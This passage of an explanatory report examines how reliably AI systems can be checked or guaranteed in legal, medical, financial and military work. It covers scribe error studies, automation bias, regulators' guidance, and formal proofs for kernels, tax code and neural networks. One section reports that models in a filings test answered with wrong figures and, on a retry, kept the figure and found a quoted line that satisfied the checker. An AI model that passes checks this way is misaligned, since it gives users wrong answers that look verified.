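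It is much harder to verify whether a case supports a point, because lawyers must judge the answers, and they disagree. In the Stanford study, an additional reviewer independently graded 48 answers and agreed with the original grade on 41. At least one of the two grades must be wrong for each of the other seven answers, which means an error rate of at least 7% across the 96 grades. Single grades this unreliable cannot certify an error rate of 1 in 1,000. Several lawyers could discuss each disputed answer to reduce these mistakes, but that would make a large test even more expensive.

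A citator can limit citations to cases that a later court has expressly overruled. It gives less protection when a valid case repeats a rule that no longer applies, as *Reynolds* did. Someone has to notice where the rule came from, so this part of checking whether a case is still good law is as hard as checking whether it supports a point.

No current method can usefully bound how often an AI system is wrong about whether a court would apply an earlier case to new facts. When a legal rule does not clearly cover or exclude those facts, there may be no settled answer until the court decides. A company could compare its system's predictions with later rulings, but most disputes end without a ruling, and those that reach a judge are often the most evenly balanced. A success rate on those cases would be of little help to a tenant deciding whether to bring a claim.

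## What does the evidence show in medicine?

How far anyone can guarantee a medical answer depends on what testers can use as the reference answer. They can check a copied drug dose against the record, but two good doctors can disagree about the same scan. The table groups four common tasks by the reference answer available.

| Task | Possible reference answer | What can make it uncertain |
|---|---|---|
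| Copying data from a record | The record | Mistakes already in the record |
| Summarising a consultation | A recording, plus a clinician's view of what matters | Clinicians differ about what a note needs |
| Checking a prescription against written rules | The rules, applied to the patient's data | Missing data or outdated rules |
| Diagnosing or predicting | A biopsy, the later course of the illness or a panel of doctors | Tests err, doctors disagree and treatment changes the outcome |

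Accurate copying is easiest to guarantee when the source is already in a database, because a program can compare each copied value with the original. It is harder when the source is speech or a picture. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested an AI scribe, a program that turns a consultation into a written record, on videos of simulated medication histories. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 data points (2%) wrong, judged against a human scribe's record. Nine of the errors were wrong dates of birth. In another, the scribe recorded the allergies of a patient who was allergic to prawns as "nil known".

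### Errors in AI-written notes

Some of the best recent evidence from real patient care comes from the University of California, Davis, where 31 doctors used an AI scribe for two months in 2024. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scribe drafted 7,545 notes and that the doctors graded 356 of them, usually on the day of the visit. A hallucination meant inaccurate information that nobody had discussed. The doctors rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. The last column counts ratings of 4 or 5.

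| Type of error | Notes with the error | Notes where it was serious |
|---|---|---|
| Omission of something the doctor would have included | 64 (18.0%) | 7 (2.0%) |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| Real information wrongly included or attributed | 33 (9.3%) | 5 (1.4%) |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 (0.6%) |

About two thirds of the notes had no errors that worried the doctors, and 19 (5.3%) had at least one serious error. Omissions were more common than hallucinations, but hallucinations were about twice as likely to be serious. One draft included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin, which the doctor had not proposed, and another wrongly listed a patient as having diabetes.

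If the graded notes were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts contained a serious error. The doctors could correct the drafts before signing them, and the study didn't count the errors that remained. Of the 960 notes with editing data, the doctors left 143 (14.9%) unchanged. Some of those drafts may have needed no changes. But the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another, so the doctors probably didn't all review the drafts equally carefully.

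The doctors had volunteered for the pilot, and each graded the notes from their own visits without comparing them with a recording. A doctor who had forgotten a patient's remark wouldn't notice that it was missing from the note, so the true omission rate may be higher than 18%.

Other studies report much lower rates, partly because they count sentences instead of notes. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences in a study of AI-written notes. They found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%, and judged that 44% of the hallucinations could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment. If each sentence in a 20-sentence note had a 1.47% chance of being hallucinated, independently of the others, the note would have a 26% chance of containing at least one hallucination and a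 12% chance of containing at least one that could affect diagnosis or treatment. Real errors probably cluster in difficult notes, which would lower both figures.

Studies also define hallucinations differently. *Beyond human ears* explains that some count only factual inaccuracies, while others include omissions and inconsistencies. A hospital can't compare two products' advertised rates unless both use the same definition and unit. To show that serious errors occur in fewer than one note in 100,000, the kind of rate at issue in Texas's 2024 settlement with Pieces Technologies, a hospital would need to grade about 300,000 notes and find no serious errors.

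*Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six scribes for primary care and found that all of them left things out. Doctors also leave things out, and *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* notes that omissions are already common in intensive care records. A scribe with an 18% omission rate could still produce better notes than a tired doctor typing at the end of the day, but the Davis study had no comparison group to test this.

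### How a true note can still be dangerous

In the Davis study, one draft left out a patient's weight loss, fatigue and change of medication. Weight loss and fatigue can be early signs of cancer, and the next doctor to read the note might not know to investigate. Every sentence in such a note could still be true and supported by the conversation, so a checker that compared each sentence with a recording would accept the note.

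To catch an omission, a checker has to decide what belongs in the note. *For the record* points out that this takes judgement, unlike transcribing speech. A program could search the recording for the names of drugs and tests and flag any missing from the note. That might have caught another of the serious omissions, a CT scan the doctor had discussed, but it would be less likely to catch a casual remark that matters only because of the patient's history.

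An omission from a patient's record can also cause a later check to miss a danger, even when the check itself works perfectly. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives the example of a program that warns a doctor not to prescribe a non-selective beta blocker to a patient with asthma. These drugs treat heart conditions and high blood pressure, but they can narrow the airways. A program can apply the rule without error by looking up the drug and the diagnosis. If an AI scribe left the asthma out of the record, the program would find no conflict. Its answer would meet its specification but would be dangerous. Similarly, a program that checks for allergies would miss a patient's penicillin allergy if a scribe had recorded "nil known".

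A company could reasonably guarantee that its software flags every prescription that breaks a listed rule, according to the data on file. The guarantee would not cover facts missing from the file or interactions missing from the list.

### Sixty-four rules for a dialysis machine

Formal methods can also check the rules themselves. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) applied them to 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated the requirements into logic, using 85 variables such as the fluid temperature and whether an alarm is on. A solver then looked for defects.

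It found no contradictions, but it flagged two requirements as redundant. One required the machine to stop the blood pump and sound an alarm if the pressure in the line returning blood to the patient fell below a limit. Another requirement stated that this pressure always stays at least 22.5 mmHg above the limit, so under the rules the alarm could never be needed. But the pressure could fall despite that requirement, for example if a needle slipped out, and the patient would then need the alarm. Hall and Eiers sensibly treat redundancy as a reason for an engineer to review the rules, not as permission to delete one.

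To find ambiguous wording, the researchers had the model translate each requirement five times and used the solver to check whether the translations meant the same thing. For twelve of the 64 requirements, they did not. For example, one requirement set an air-detection threshold for blood flow of "0 to 200 mL/min" and another set one for "200 to 400 mL/min", so it was unclear which applied at exactly 200. The model rewrote all twelve until its translations agreed. This agreement shows that the model now translates the wording consistently, but an engineer still has to confirm that the resulting interpretation is the safe one.

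Hall and Eiers also wrote a faulty version of each requirement and inserted these one at a time. Their system detected 63 of the 64 faults. In one faulty version, the machine had to do the opposite of disconnecting the patient and sounding an alarm when the dialysis fluid fell below 33°C. The full set of requirements remained consistent whichever fault was inserted, so a check for contradictions would have caught none of them. The system caught them by comparing each faulty requirement with the original, but a manufacturer whose original is wrong has no correct version to compare it with.

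The system missed one fault because the 85 variables could not capture how the faulty requirement differed from the original. The fake doctor's note described earlier could pass Amazon's checks for a similar reason.

The solver also helped the model answer questions about what the machine must do. The researchers gave the model 65 scenarios and had the solver check its answers against the translated rules. Without feedback, the solver accepted 55.4% of the final answers. When the model received the rules it had broken and a specific machine state showing why its answer was wrong, the solver accepted 98.5%. But these figures measure only agreement with the translated rules, and the researchers did not directly measure how faithful the translation was. The logic also describes the machine at a single moment, so it can only approximate a rule such as "the blood pump stops and remains stopped".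 Hall and Eiers warn against using the results in safety-critical work without independent expert review.

### When doctors disagree about the right answer

Diagnoses often can't be checked against a rulebook like the one for dialysis. Testers may have to use the opinion of a panel of specialists as the reference answer, and specialists disagree. In a 2015 study of breast biopsies, Joann Elmore and colleagues compared the diagnoses of 115 American pathologists with those of a three-member expert panel. The pathologists agreed with the panel 75% of the time overall, but the rate was 96% for invasive cancer and only 48% for atypia, in which cells look abnormal without being cancerous. The three experts, working separately, had all agreed in just 75% of cases before they discussed the rest.

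Mistakes in the panel's reference answers limit how low an error rate a test can certify. Waiting to see what happens to the patient sometimes gives a better reference answer. But suppose a system predicts that a patient is about to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and her doctor gives her antibiotics. If she stays well, nobody can tell whether the treatment worked or the prediction was wrong.

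### Do doctors catch wrong AI advice?

Doctors can miss a medical AI's errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion despite evidence against it. This makes them a weaker final safeguard than sellers of medical AI often suggest.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

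| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Suppose an AI system gets 5% of mammograms wrong. If a very experienced radiologist corrected 82.3% of those errors, about 0.9% of all mammograms would keep a wrong AI rating. If she corrected only 45.5%, as in the experiment, about 2.7% would, three times as many. The experiment used simulated advice with an unusually high error rate, so these figures are not estimates for a real clinic. But they show that a hospital can't assume a doctor will be as accurate after seeing the AI's answer as she would be without it.

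The problem also occurs outside imaging. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which a language model's wrong advice biased doctors' diagnoses.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were unaided. The tenfold figure presumably refers to odds, since a probability that starts above 10% can't rise tenfold. Whether such a tool helps overall depends on how often it is wrong and whether its errors occur in cases the doctor would have got right.

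Doctors can also fail to use good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial that randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. So on these cases, adding a doctor probably removed some correct answers as well as some wrong ones. The cases were prepared in advance, whereas in practice a doctor first has to work out what to ask the patient.

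In a later, more favourable trial, doctors who received information in stages did modestly better with GPT-4's help, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. The paper suggests that the benefits may be larger when doctors are also trained to use AI, though its own simulation showed signs of over-reliance.

Explaining the AI's recommendations is a less promising remedy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that showing the reasons for a recommendation doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong recommendations. A general warning that the AI makes mistakes seems unlikely to do much better, because it doesn't identify which recommendations are wrong.

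Medical experience helps more. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast imaging decisions, a higher level of radiology training cut the odds of automation bias by about 91%, but only 20 trainees took part. And in the mammogram experiment, even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

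### What the FDA asks for

The FDA regulates medical devices in the United States, including many AI systems. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals, so its makers don't need the FDA's authorisation to sell it. The FDA's guidance on decision support, which it reissued on 29 January 2026, explains the four conditions for the exemption:

- The software doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
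- It works with medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a treatment guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decision and doesn't replace it.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

An alert about a drug interaction can qualify for the FDA's exemption, but a sepsis alarm can't, partly because a doctor has too little time to review it. The FDA recognises that automation bias increases when a decision is urgent. It recommends that makers of exempt software describe in plain language the data and studies behind its recommendations, and that the software point out missing patient information.

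This exemption depends heavily on the doctor's review. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment could examine the mammograms and judge for themselves, but many still gave the wrong rating. A description of the software's data and studies may help a doctor decide whether to trust it in general, but it is less likely to show her that a particular recommendation is wrong.

For AI systems that do count as devices, the FDA set out the evidence it wants in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). This guidance was still a draft in July 2026, and a final version would not be binding. It recommends that makers set criteria for success in advance and test the device on data that its developers have not seen, generally from different hospitals. It also recommends that they report results for groups such as women and older patients, since good average performance can hide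 poor performance in one group. For a tool that helps doctors interpret images, the main evidence is usually a comparison of how doctors perform with and without it.

The draft defines a reference standard, its term for the reference answer, as the "best available representative truth". It asks makers to describe the uncertainty in that standard and, if clinicians supplied it, how much they disagreed. It also encourages makers to monitor a device after sale, because its performance can decline as patients, equipment or working practices change.

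All of this evidence is statistical, and the draft's validation recommendations don't call for a proof that the device's answers are correct. The FDA's older guidance on software validation, reprinted in Pharmaceutical Manufacturing's *General Principles of Software Validation*, recommends no "specific technique or method". A maker could submit a formal proof about a pump's alarm as part of its evidence, or it could rely on testing. The FDA looks for reasonable assurance that a device is safe and effective, so FDA authorisation doesn't support a company's claim that its device is never wrong.

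## What does the evidence show in finance?

An analyst's report on a company contains claims that range from easy to impossible to check in advance. A program can check the arithmetic in "Profit rose by 12%" from the two profit figures. Confirming that those figures match the company's accounts is harder, because someone has to find the right numbers in a document that can run to hundreds of pages. Checking whether the company has complied with a written rule, such as a limit on its debt, also requires the rule to be clear. "The company is worth $200 million" is a valuation, which depends on assumptions about the future. Nobody can check a forecast such as "Profit will rise again next year" until next year's results appear.

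### Why proving a calculation doesn't prove a forecast

One standard method values a company by adding up all the cash it will pay its owners, with later payments counting for less. Suppose the company pays an amount *C* in a year's time, the payments then grow at a rate *g* every year, and investors want a return of *r*, which is higher than *g*. The total is

value = *C*/(*r* − *g*)

If a company's first payment is $10 million, its payments grow at 3% and the required return is 8%, the company is worth $10 million / (0.08 − 0.03) = $200 million. A mathematician can prove the formula, and a program can do the division without error. At 4% growth, the same formula gives $250 million, and the proof doesn't establish which growth rate the company will achieve.

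A lender can test its forecasts against past loans, but the results hold only while conditions stay similar. Suppose its model correctly gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of defaulting. If they default independently, the number of defaults will be between about 173 and 227 in 95% of cases. In a recession, many borrowers lose their jobs at once, and the number could be twice as high even though the lender's software calculated correctly.

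### Reading figures from company filings

Nandula (2026), in *Show Your Work*, gave ten small models 1,000 questions about 90 sets of accounts that large US companies had filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the country's financial markets regulator. The models had to support each figure with a page number and an exact quotation, and a program checked that the quotation was on that page and contained the figure. Depending on the model and its settings, between 16 and 167 answers per 1,000 were wrong but passed every check.

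One question was about Bank of America's net change in derivatives over nine months. The model quoted the correct line, which contained four figures, but answered −2,874 instead of 3,145, which was in a different column. In the basic setup, 57% of the errors that passed the checker were wrong units or scale, such as thousands instead of millions, and another 30% came from the wrong column or period on the right line. The quotation was genuine in all these cases, so the checker accepted it.

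Giving a model a second attempt after a failed check never reduced the number of wrong answers that passed, and for four models it significantly increased them. On the second attempt, a model could keep its wrong figure and find a line that contained it. Having the models reason at length before answering worked better. Qwen3.5-9B in its reasoning mode had the fewest wrong answers that passed, with 16, or about 2.4% of its accepted answers to the 875 answerable questions. However, it answered only 74.6% of those questions correctly.

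A program could avoid many of these errors by fetching figures from the machine-readable tags that US companies attach to them in their filings, instead of reading the page. The tags record each figure's value, unit and period, and Nandula used them as the reference answers. A program that fetched the tagged figure couldn't confuse two columns, but it could still choose the wrong tag or repeat a company's tagging mistake.

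Larger models also misread accounts. Spörer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, tested 20 models on 2,967 questions about 495 annual reports from around the world. Several of the models have since been replaced by newer versions. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate, at 88.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest hallucination rate, at 0.08%, but its accuracy was only 76.6%. The study counted a real number taken from the wrong row or year as an error but not as a hallucination, so a company could truthfully advertise a hallucination rate below 0.1% for a system that gave wrong or incomplete answers to almost a quarter of the questions.

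People who answered the same kinds of questions were 82.8% accurate, but the comparison favours the models because the models' scores leave out questions for which the search software failed to find the right passage. Those cases made up about half of all failures. Spörer also had to correct 82 reference answers after people reviewed the model answers that an AI judge had marked wrong. That review would have missed any mistake that appeared in both the reference answer and the models' answers.

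A more recent test, Vals AI's *Finance Agent* (2026), covers work that a junior investment banker might do. The models had access to company filings, web search and a calculator to answer 450 unpublished questions, and three AI models graded the answers. As of 29 October, Gemini 4 Argon had the highest score, 65.4%, which included credit for partly complete answers. Vals AI gives two figures for the share of questions on which the best model passed every check, 50.9% and 55.8%. By either figure, the model failed at least one check on more than two in five questions.

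The best score was 84.8% for analysing earnings announcements but only 34.5% for financial modelling, which includes valuing companies from their expected future cash flows. Each question was designed to have a single right answer, so the modelling score measures whether an AI builds the expected calculation, not whether its valuation proves accurate.

### Putting accounting rules into a financial agent

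In *VERAFI*, Akinfaderin and Subramanian (2026) tried to reduce such errors by giving a model explicit rules. The researchers, who work at AWS, used its Automated Reasoning checks to turn accounting and regulatory requirements into more than 80 formal rules. One defines return on assets as net income divided by average total assets.

An AI judge graded the system's answers to questions about filings from American Water Works, AMD, American Express and Boeing. A model given only passages from the filings scored 52.4% for factual correctness. Adding a calculator, a programming tool and web search raised the score to 90.4%, and adding the rules raised it to 94.7%.

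VERAFI ("Verified Agentic Financial Intelligence") doesn't use a solver to verify its answers. It puts the rules into the model's instructions and relies on the model to follow them, so it can't guarantee that an answer obeys them. The paper attributes the last 4.3 percentage points of improvement to fewer mathematical and logical errors, but it doesn't classify the errors that the rules removed or the 5.3% that remained. It also doesn't state the number of questions. Every score on two of its four measures of how well the search found the right passages is a multiple of 1/21, which suggests that there were only 21 questions. If so, the rules raised the total by less than the value of one question, and nearly all of the improvement came from the tools.

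### Turning tax law into code

Tax is the strongest case for proof in finance because much of tax law already describes a calculation. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language for translating such laws into code a computer can run. The language was developed largely at Inria, a French research institute.

Their main example is section 121 of the US tax code, which resembles the rule in the earlier example of the woman who sold her flat. A seller who has owned and lived in her home for at least two of the previous five years can exclude some of the gain from her taxable income. The law sets the limit in two steps:

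- General rule: the seller can exclude up to $250,000.
- Exception: a married couple filing jointly can exclude up to $500,000 if either has owned the home for long enough, both have lived there for long enough, and neither has used the exemption in the previous two years.

Suppose a couple who meet these conditions make a gain of $400,000. A program that applied only the general rule would tax them on $150,000, but under the exception they owe nothing. Programmers usually write the special case first and the general one last, reversing the statute's order. The programming language Catala uses default logic, in which a general conclusion holds unless an exception applies. Programmers can keep the law's order and place each piece of code beside the paragraph it translates, so a lawyer can compare the two.

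Merigoux and colleagues used a proof assistant to show that the core steps for converting Catala into ordinary code preserve its meaning. As with Amazon's checks, the proof doesn't cover the first translation, from the statute into Catala. But translating the law exposed problems that ordinary reading can miss. When they encoded the French family benefits, they found a bug in the government's official software. Catala also counts lengths of time in days, so someone has to decide whether "two years" means 730 days or 731 when the period includes a leap day. If it means 731, a seller who lived in her home for 730 days doesn't qualify.

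### How well AI writes tax code

Translating law by hand is slow, so Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, had language models translate US tax forms and their instructions into a formal language such as Lean, with one small function for each box on a form. The system ran the functions on sample returns, had the model rewrite any that gave a wrong result, and then tested the finished program on returns that accountants had prepared separately. One of the researchers works at Pramaana Labs, which sells proofs of tax answers.

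Without such a program, GPT-6 completed 38% of the test returns correctly, or 66% with web search. The program it wrote completed all of them correctly. Other models scored lower, with Claude Opus 5.5's program completing 85% after the same kind of correction. The paper describes a test set of 51 returns, but its percentages for 2025 fit 40 returns for the programs and 50 for the unaided models. Even with a perfect score on 40 returns, the true error rate could be as high as 7.2%, at 95% confidence.

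A smaller experiment in the same paper provides stronger support for using proof. Han and colleagues picked 50 boxes at random and used an AI tool to compare Claude Opus 5.5's code for each with the reference code. The tool proved that the two versions always agreed for 43 boxes and found inputs on which they differed for the other seven. Claude's code was wrong in six of these cases. In the seventh, the reference code was wrong, because it gave some widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 when the official instructions specified $200,000. The accountants' returns ran only about 73% of the alternative paths through the code, so testing with them could miss an error on one of the others. A proof of equivalence covers every path, but it would not have revealed the $400,000 error if Claude had made the same mistake.

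Models that fill in tax returns themselves have improved but still make frequent errors. *TaxCalcBench*, the source of the accountants' returns, reported in July 2025 that the best models got fewer than a third of those returns right. *TaxLab*, an independent test from Columbia University's DAPLab, tested nine current models on 55 invented cases for the 2025 tax year. The researchers wrote 3,142 rules to produce the reference answers, and an accountant checked every rule against its official source.

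The models in TaxLab also had to notice when a fact was missing and ask a simulated taxpayer for it. Claude Fable 5.1 reached the right final result most often, on 81.8% of the returns, and got about 10 of the 55 wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 most often got every checked box right, on 64% of the returns, but its error rate on the deduction for medical and dental costs was more than five times its average. When a return's facts are complete, a reviewed set of rules is therefore a better basis for a guarantee than a model's own calculation, though a model may be useful for collecting the facts.

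### What tax code leaves out

A program can't settle a dispute about how long a seller lived in her home. The answer depends on evidence such as electricity bills and neighbours' memories, and the program can only apply the rule to whichever answer it receives.

A tax program proved correct can give wrong answers after the law changes. In 2025, Congress raised the limit on deducting state and local taxes from $10,000 to $40,000 for most taxpayers, with a lower limit for those on high incomes. A program proved correct for 2024 would have calculated too much tax for many people in 2025, although its proof would still be valid for the old rule.

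Other parts of tax law require judgement rather than calculation. US businesses can deduct "ordinary and necessary" expenses, and a program can subtract an expense once someone has decided that it qualifies. In *Welch v. Helvering* (1933), a man had paid the debts of his bankrupt former employer to win back customers' trust for his own business. The Supreme Court accepted the payments might have been necessary but decided they were not ordinary. A programmer could encode that decision, but it wouldn't settle whether a photographer can deduct a trip to Iceland. Merigoux and colleagues designed Catala for areas of law that leave little room for such judgements.

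### How bank supervisors treat model error

US bank supervisors assume that models will sometimes be wrong. In their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, they asked banks to manage this as "model risk", the risk of losses from decisions based on a model's output. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which warns that material risk can remain even after rigorous validation.

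The guidance recommends that banks:

- understand a model's limitations and, if they must use it before validation is complete, consider limiting its use;
- keep comparing its output with what actually happens, and adjust or rebuild it if its performance declines;
- subject it to "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of its developers and have enough influence to get it changed.

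The guidance also recommends that banks validate the models they buy, even if the seller keeps the code secret. A seller's guarantee would not replace that work. However, the guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The Federal Reserve excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules from its definition of a model unless they rest on a statistical, economic or financial theory. This resembles the distinction between a calculation that someone can prove and an estimate that needs testing against events. Its guidance also excludes generative AI, such as language models, and AI agents, because they are new and changing quickly. Banks have to choose their own controls for these systems, though KPMG (2026) reports that the agencies plan to ask for information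 about them.

### Where a finance guarantee can hold

A tax software company could reasonably guarantee that its program fills in a listed set of 2025 forms according to the official instructions, given the facts a customer enters. It could support this with proofs that its code matches a reference version, and with accountants' review of that version. The guarantee would have to exclude false or missing facts, later changes in the law, and judgements such as whether an expense is ordinary.

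A company that sells software to analysts could guarantee that the software's arithmetic is correct and that each figure matches a specified tag in a company's filing. For a valuation, it could guarantee only that the result follows from the stated assumptions. An investor should therefore ask how much the result changes when the assumptions do, since in the earlier example one extra percentage point of growth added $50 million. A lender can guarantee that its default forecasts have stayed within a stated error rate on past loans, but not that they will in the next recession.

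## What does the evidence show in defence?

An army may never learn whether a person it killed was a combatant, whereas a lender eventually learns whether a borrower has defaulted. If the army does find out, it often keeps the result secret, so outsiders can't check a claimed error rate. An enemy also has reasons to cause errors. If a targeting system misreads one camouflage pattern in a million, testers will almost certainly miss it, but an enemy who discovers the pattern can paint it on every vehicle. A targeting system may also have to work in conditions its testers never tried, such as smoke or crowds.

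An enemy will look for the cases that a test left out. A proof that covers every possible input leaves no exception to find, as long as its assumptions hold. Engineers have produced such proofs for some military software.

### The seL4 kernel

In 2009, Australian researchers completed a machine-checked proof that the C code of seL4, a small kernel, always behaves as its specification requires. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls which memory each program can use and how programs communicate. This one has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code (instructions written directly for the processor). Testing had already found 16 defects, and the work on the proof uncovered another 144.

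The proof rules out whole classes of common programming errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. But the seL4 project acknowledges that users may expect behaviour that the proved properties don't cover. It also publishes a list of assumptions in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, including that:

- the hardware works as specified and nobody has tampered with it;
- the assembly code, the code that starts the kernel and the code that manages the processor's caches are correct;
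- devices that can write directly to memory are switched off or trustworthy.

The proofs also don't cover secrets that leak through timing, such as when a program infers a password from how long an operation takes. The original proof assumed a correct compiler, but later proofs for some processors extend to the binary code that the machine runs. The project argues that a complete list of assumptions is an advantage, because a buyer can examine a few specific points instead of many thousands of lines of code.

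### An attack on a helicopter in flight

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested this approach in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). In 2013, it hired a red team of professional hackers to attack the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly itself. They broke into the original software and could have crashed the helicopter or sent it wherever they liked.

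Fisher explains in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that researchers developed their tools on a small open-source quadcopter. Boeing's engineers then applied them to the helicopter, dividing its software into compartments and using seL4 to control communication between them. A hacker who took over the camera's software would therefore be unable to alter the flight controls.

The red team attacked again in February 2017, during the flight described in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*. A safety pilot was on board, or two test pilots according to DARPA. The red team used malicious camera software and a virus on a USB stick that someone had inserted during maintenance. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019), the attackers compromised some subsystems but could not affect the helicopter's safe operation.

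One team's failed attack is weak evidence that every attack would fail. The proof is much stronger evidence about the kernel, and the trial adds some evidence that the proof's assumptions held on a real aircraft. Neither shows that the other software's output is correct. A drone running on seL4 could still attack the wrong building if its recognition software misclassified an image, because a kernel that works correctly would still pass on the wrong result.

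Collins Aerospace (2025) reported that its team had completed an initial integration of seL4 with mission software for autonomous aircraft.

### Proving a property of a neural network

A neural network is harder to verify than a kernel because its behaviour depends on numbers adjusted in training rather than on written rules. The best-known attempt to verify one involved ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. A prototype used 45 small networks. Each received five numbers, including the distance to the other aircraft and both aircraft's speeds, and scored five options: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict".

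*Reluplex* (2017) presents a solver that can prove properties of these networks. One such property is that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. The researchers expressed "directly ahead and approaching" as a range for each of the five inputs, and the solver searched those ranges for an input that would violate the property. If no such input exists, the property holds for every combination of values in those ranges, which testing could not show. Reluplex proved several such properties, found an input that violated another, and ran out of time on one more.

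The search can take so long because each unit in the network can be either on or off. A unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds up the results to get a number *x*. If *x* is positive, the unit is on and outputs *x*. Otherwise it is off and outputs 0. If we knew which units were on, the rest of the problem would be a set of linear inequalities, which computers solve quickly. But each ACAS Xu network has 300 units and so up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, as many as for the 300 yes-or-no facts discussed earlier.

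*Reluplex* also proves that deciding whether such a violation exists is NP-complete. This means that a proposed violation is quick to check, but that a fast method for finding one in every network would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The proof shows that a network can imitate a logical formula. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Then "not *a*" is 1 − *a*, and "*a* or *b* or *c*" is

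1 − max(0, 1 − *a* − *b* − *c*)

which is 0 only when all three are 0. Extra units force every input to be 0 or 1. If the network adds up the results of *n* such statements, it can output *n* only if they can all be true together. This is the propositional logic problem described earlier, with its exponential worst case.

Reluplex often avoids the worst case by solving the linear part first, even if some units' outputs don't yet match their inputs. It then repairs the mismatches, and handles a unit's "on" and "off" cases separately only when necessary. According to *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018), this let it verify networks about ten times as large as earlier methods could. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, a type often used to recognise images.

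Even these proofs assume that the aircraft's sensors measure the distance correctly. The solver also rounds numbers as it calculates, so a rounding error could in principle hide a violation.

### Why "this object is a combatant" is not such a property

A solver can prove only a relation between a network's inputs and outputs. In ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, "directly ahead and approaching" describes the inputs. A network that examines photographs takes in the brightness values of pixels, and no set of pixel values means "combatant". A soldier out of uniform and a farmer carrying a rifle to protect his sheep could produce the same picture. A network that gives one answer to that picture must be wrong about one of them, however large or well trained it is.

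More sensors would distinguish some of these cases, but a person's legal status also depends on facts that sensors may not capture. For example, soldiers who surrender are protected from attack, and civilians can lose protection while they take a direct part in the fighting.

Engineers can prove that small changes to a picture don't alter the label a neural network gives it, which is useful when an enemy is trying to fool the network. *DeepSafe* (2017) looks for regions of inputs that a network always labels the same way, and uses a tool called Reluplex to verify those regions. But if a network labels a picture of a school bus as a tank, such a proof would show only that the network also labels every slightly altered version of the picture as a tank.

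### The Patriot incidents of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the US Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly planes. On 23 March 2003, a Patriot killed both crew members of a British Tornado. Britain's board of inquiry found that the system had classified the plane as a missile that homes in on radar, because the plane's flight path matched criteria broad enough to cover many such missiles. The system had worked as specified and still misidentified the plane. The plane's identification signal was probably not working, and the Patriot's crew had about a minute to decide. On 2 April, another Patriot killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 after the system misidentified his plane as a ballistic missile.

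The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that Patriots had engaged nine ballistic missiles, with eight successes confirmed and one probable. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the same period. The board criticised operating procedures that were largely automatic and training that taught crews to trust the software. Both were better suited to a heavy missile attack than to airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

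When friendly planes far outnumber missiles, even a very accurate classifier will be wrong in many of its alarms. If it mistook one mission in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. The actual share is uncertain because there were so few engagements. Two of the eleven targets, or 18%, were friendly planes, but even if those eleven were a fair sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 52%.

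### The disputed 90% figure for Lavender

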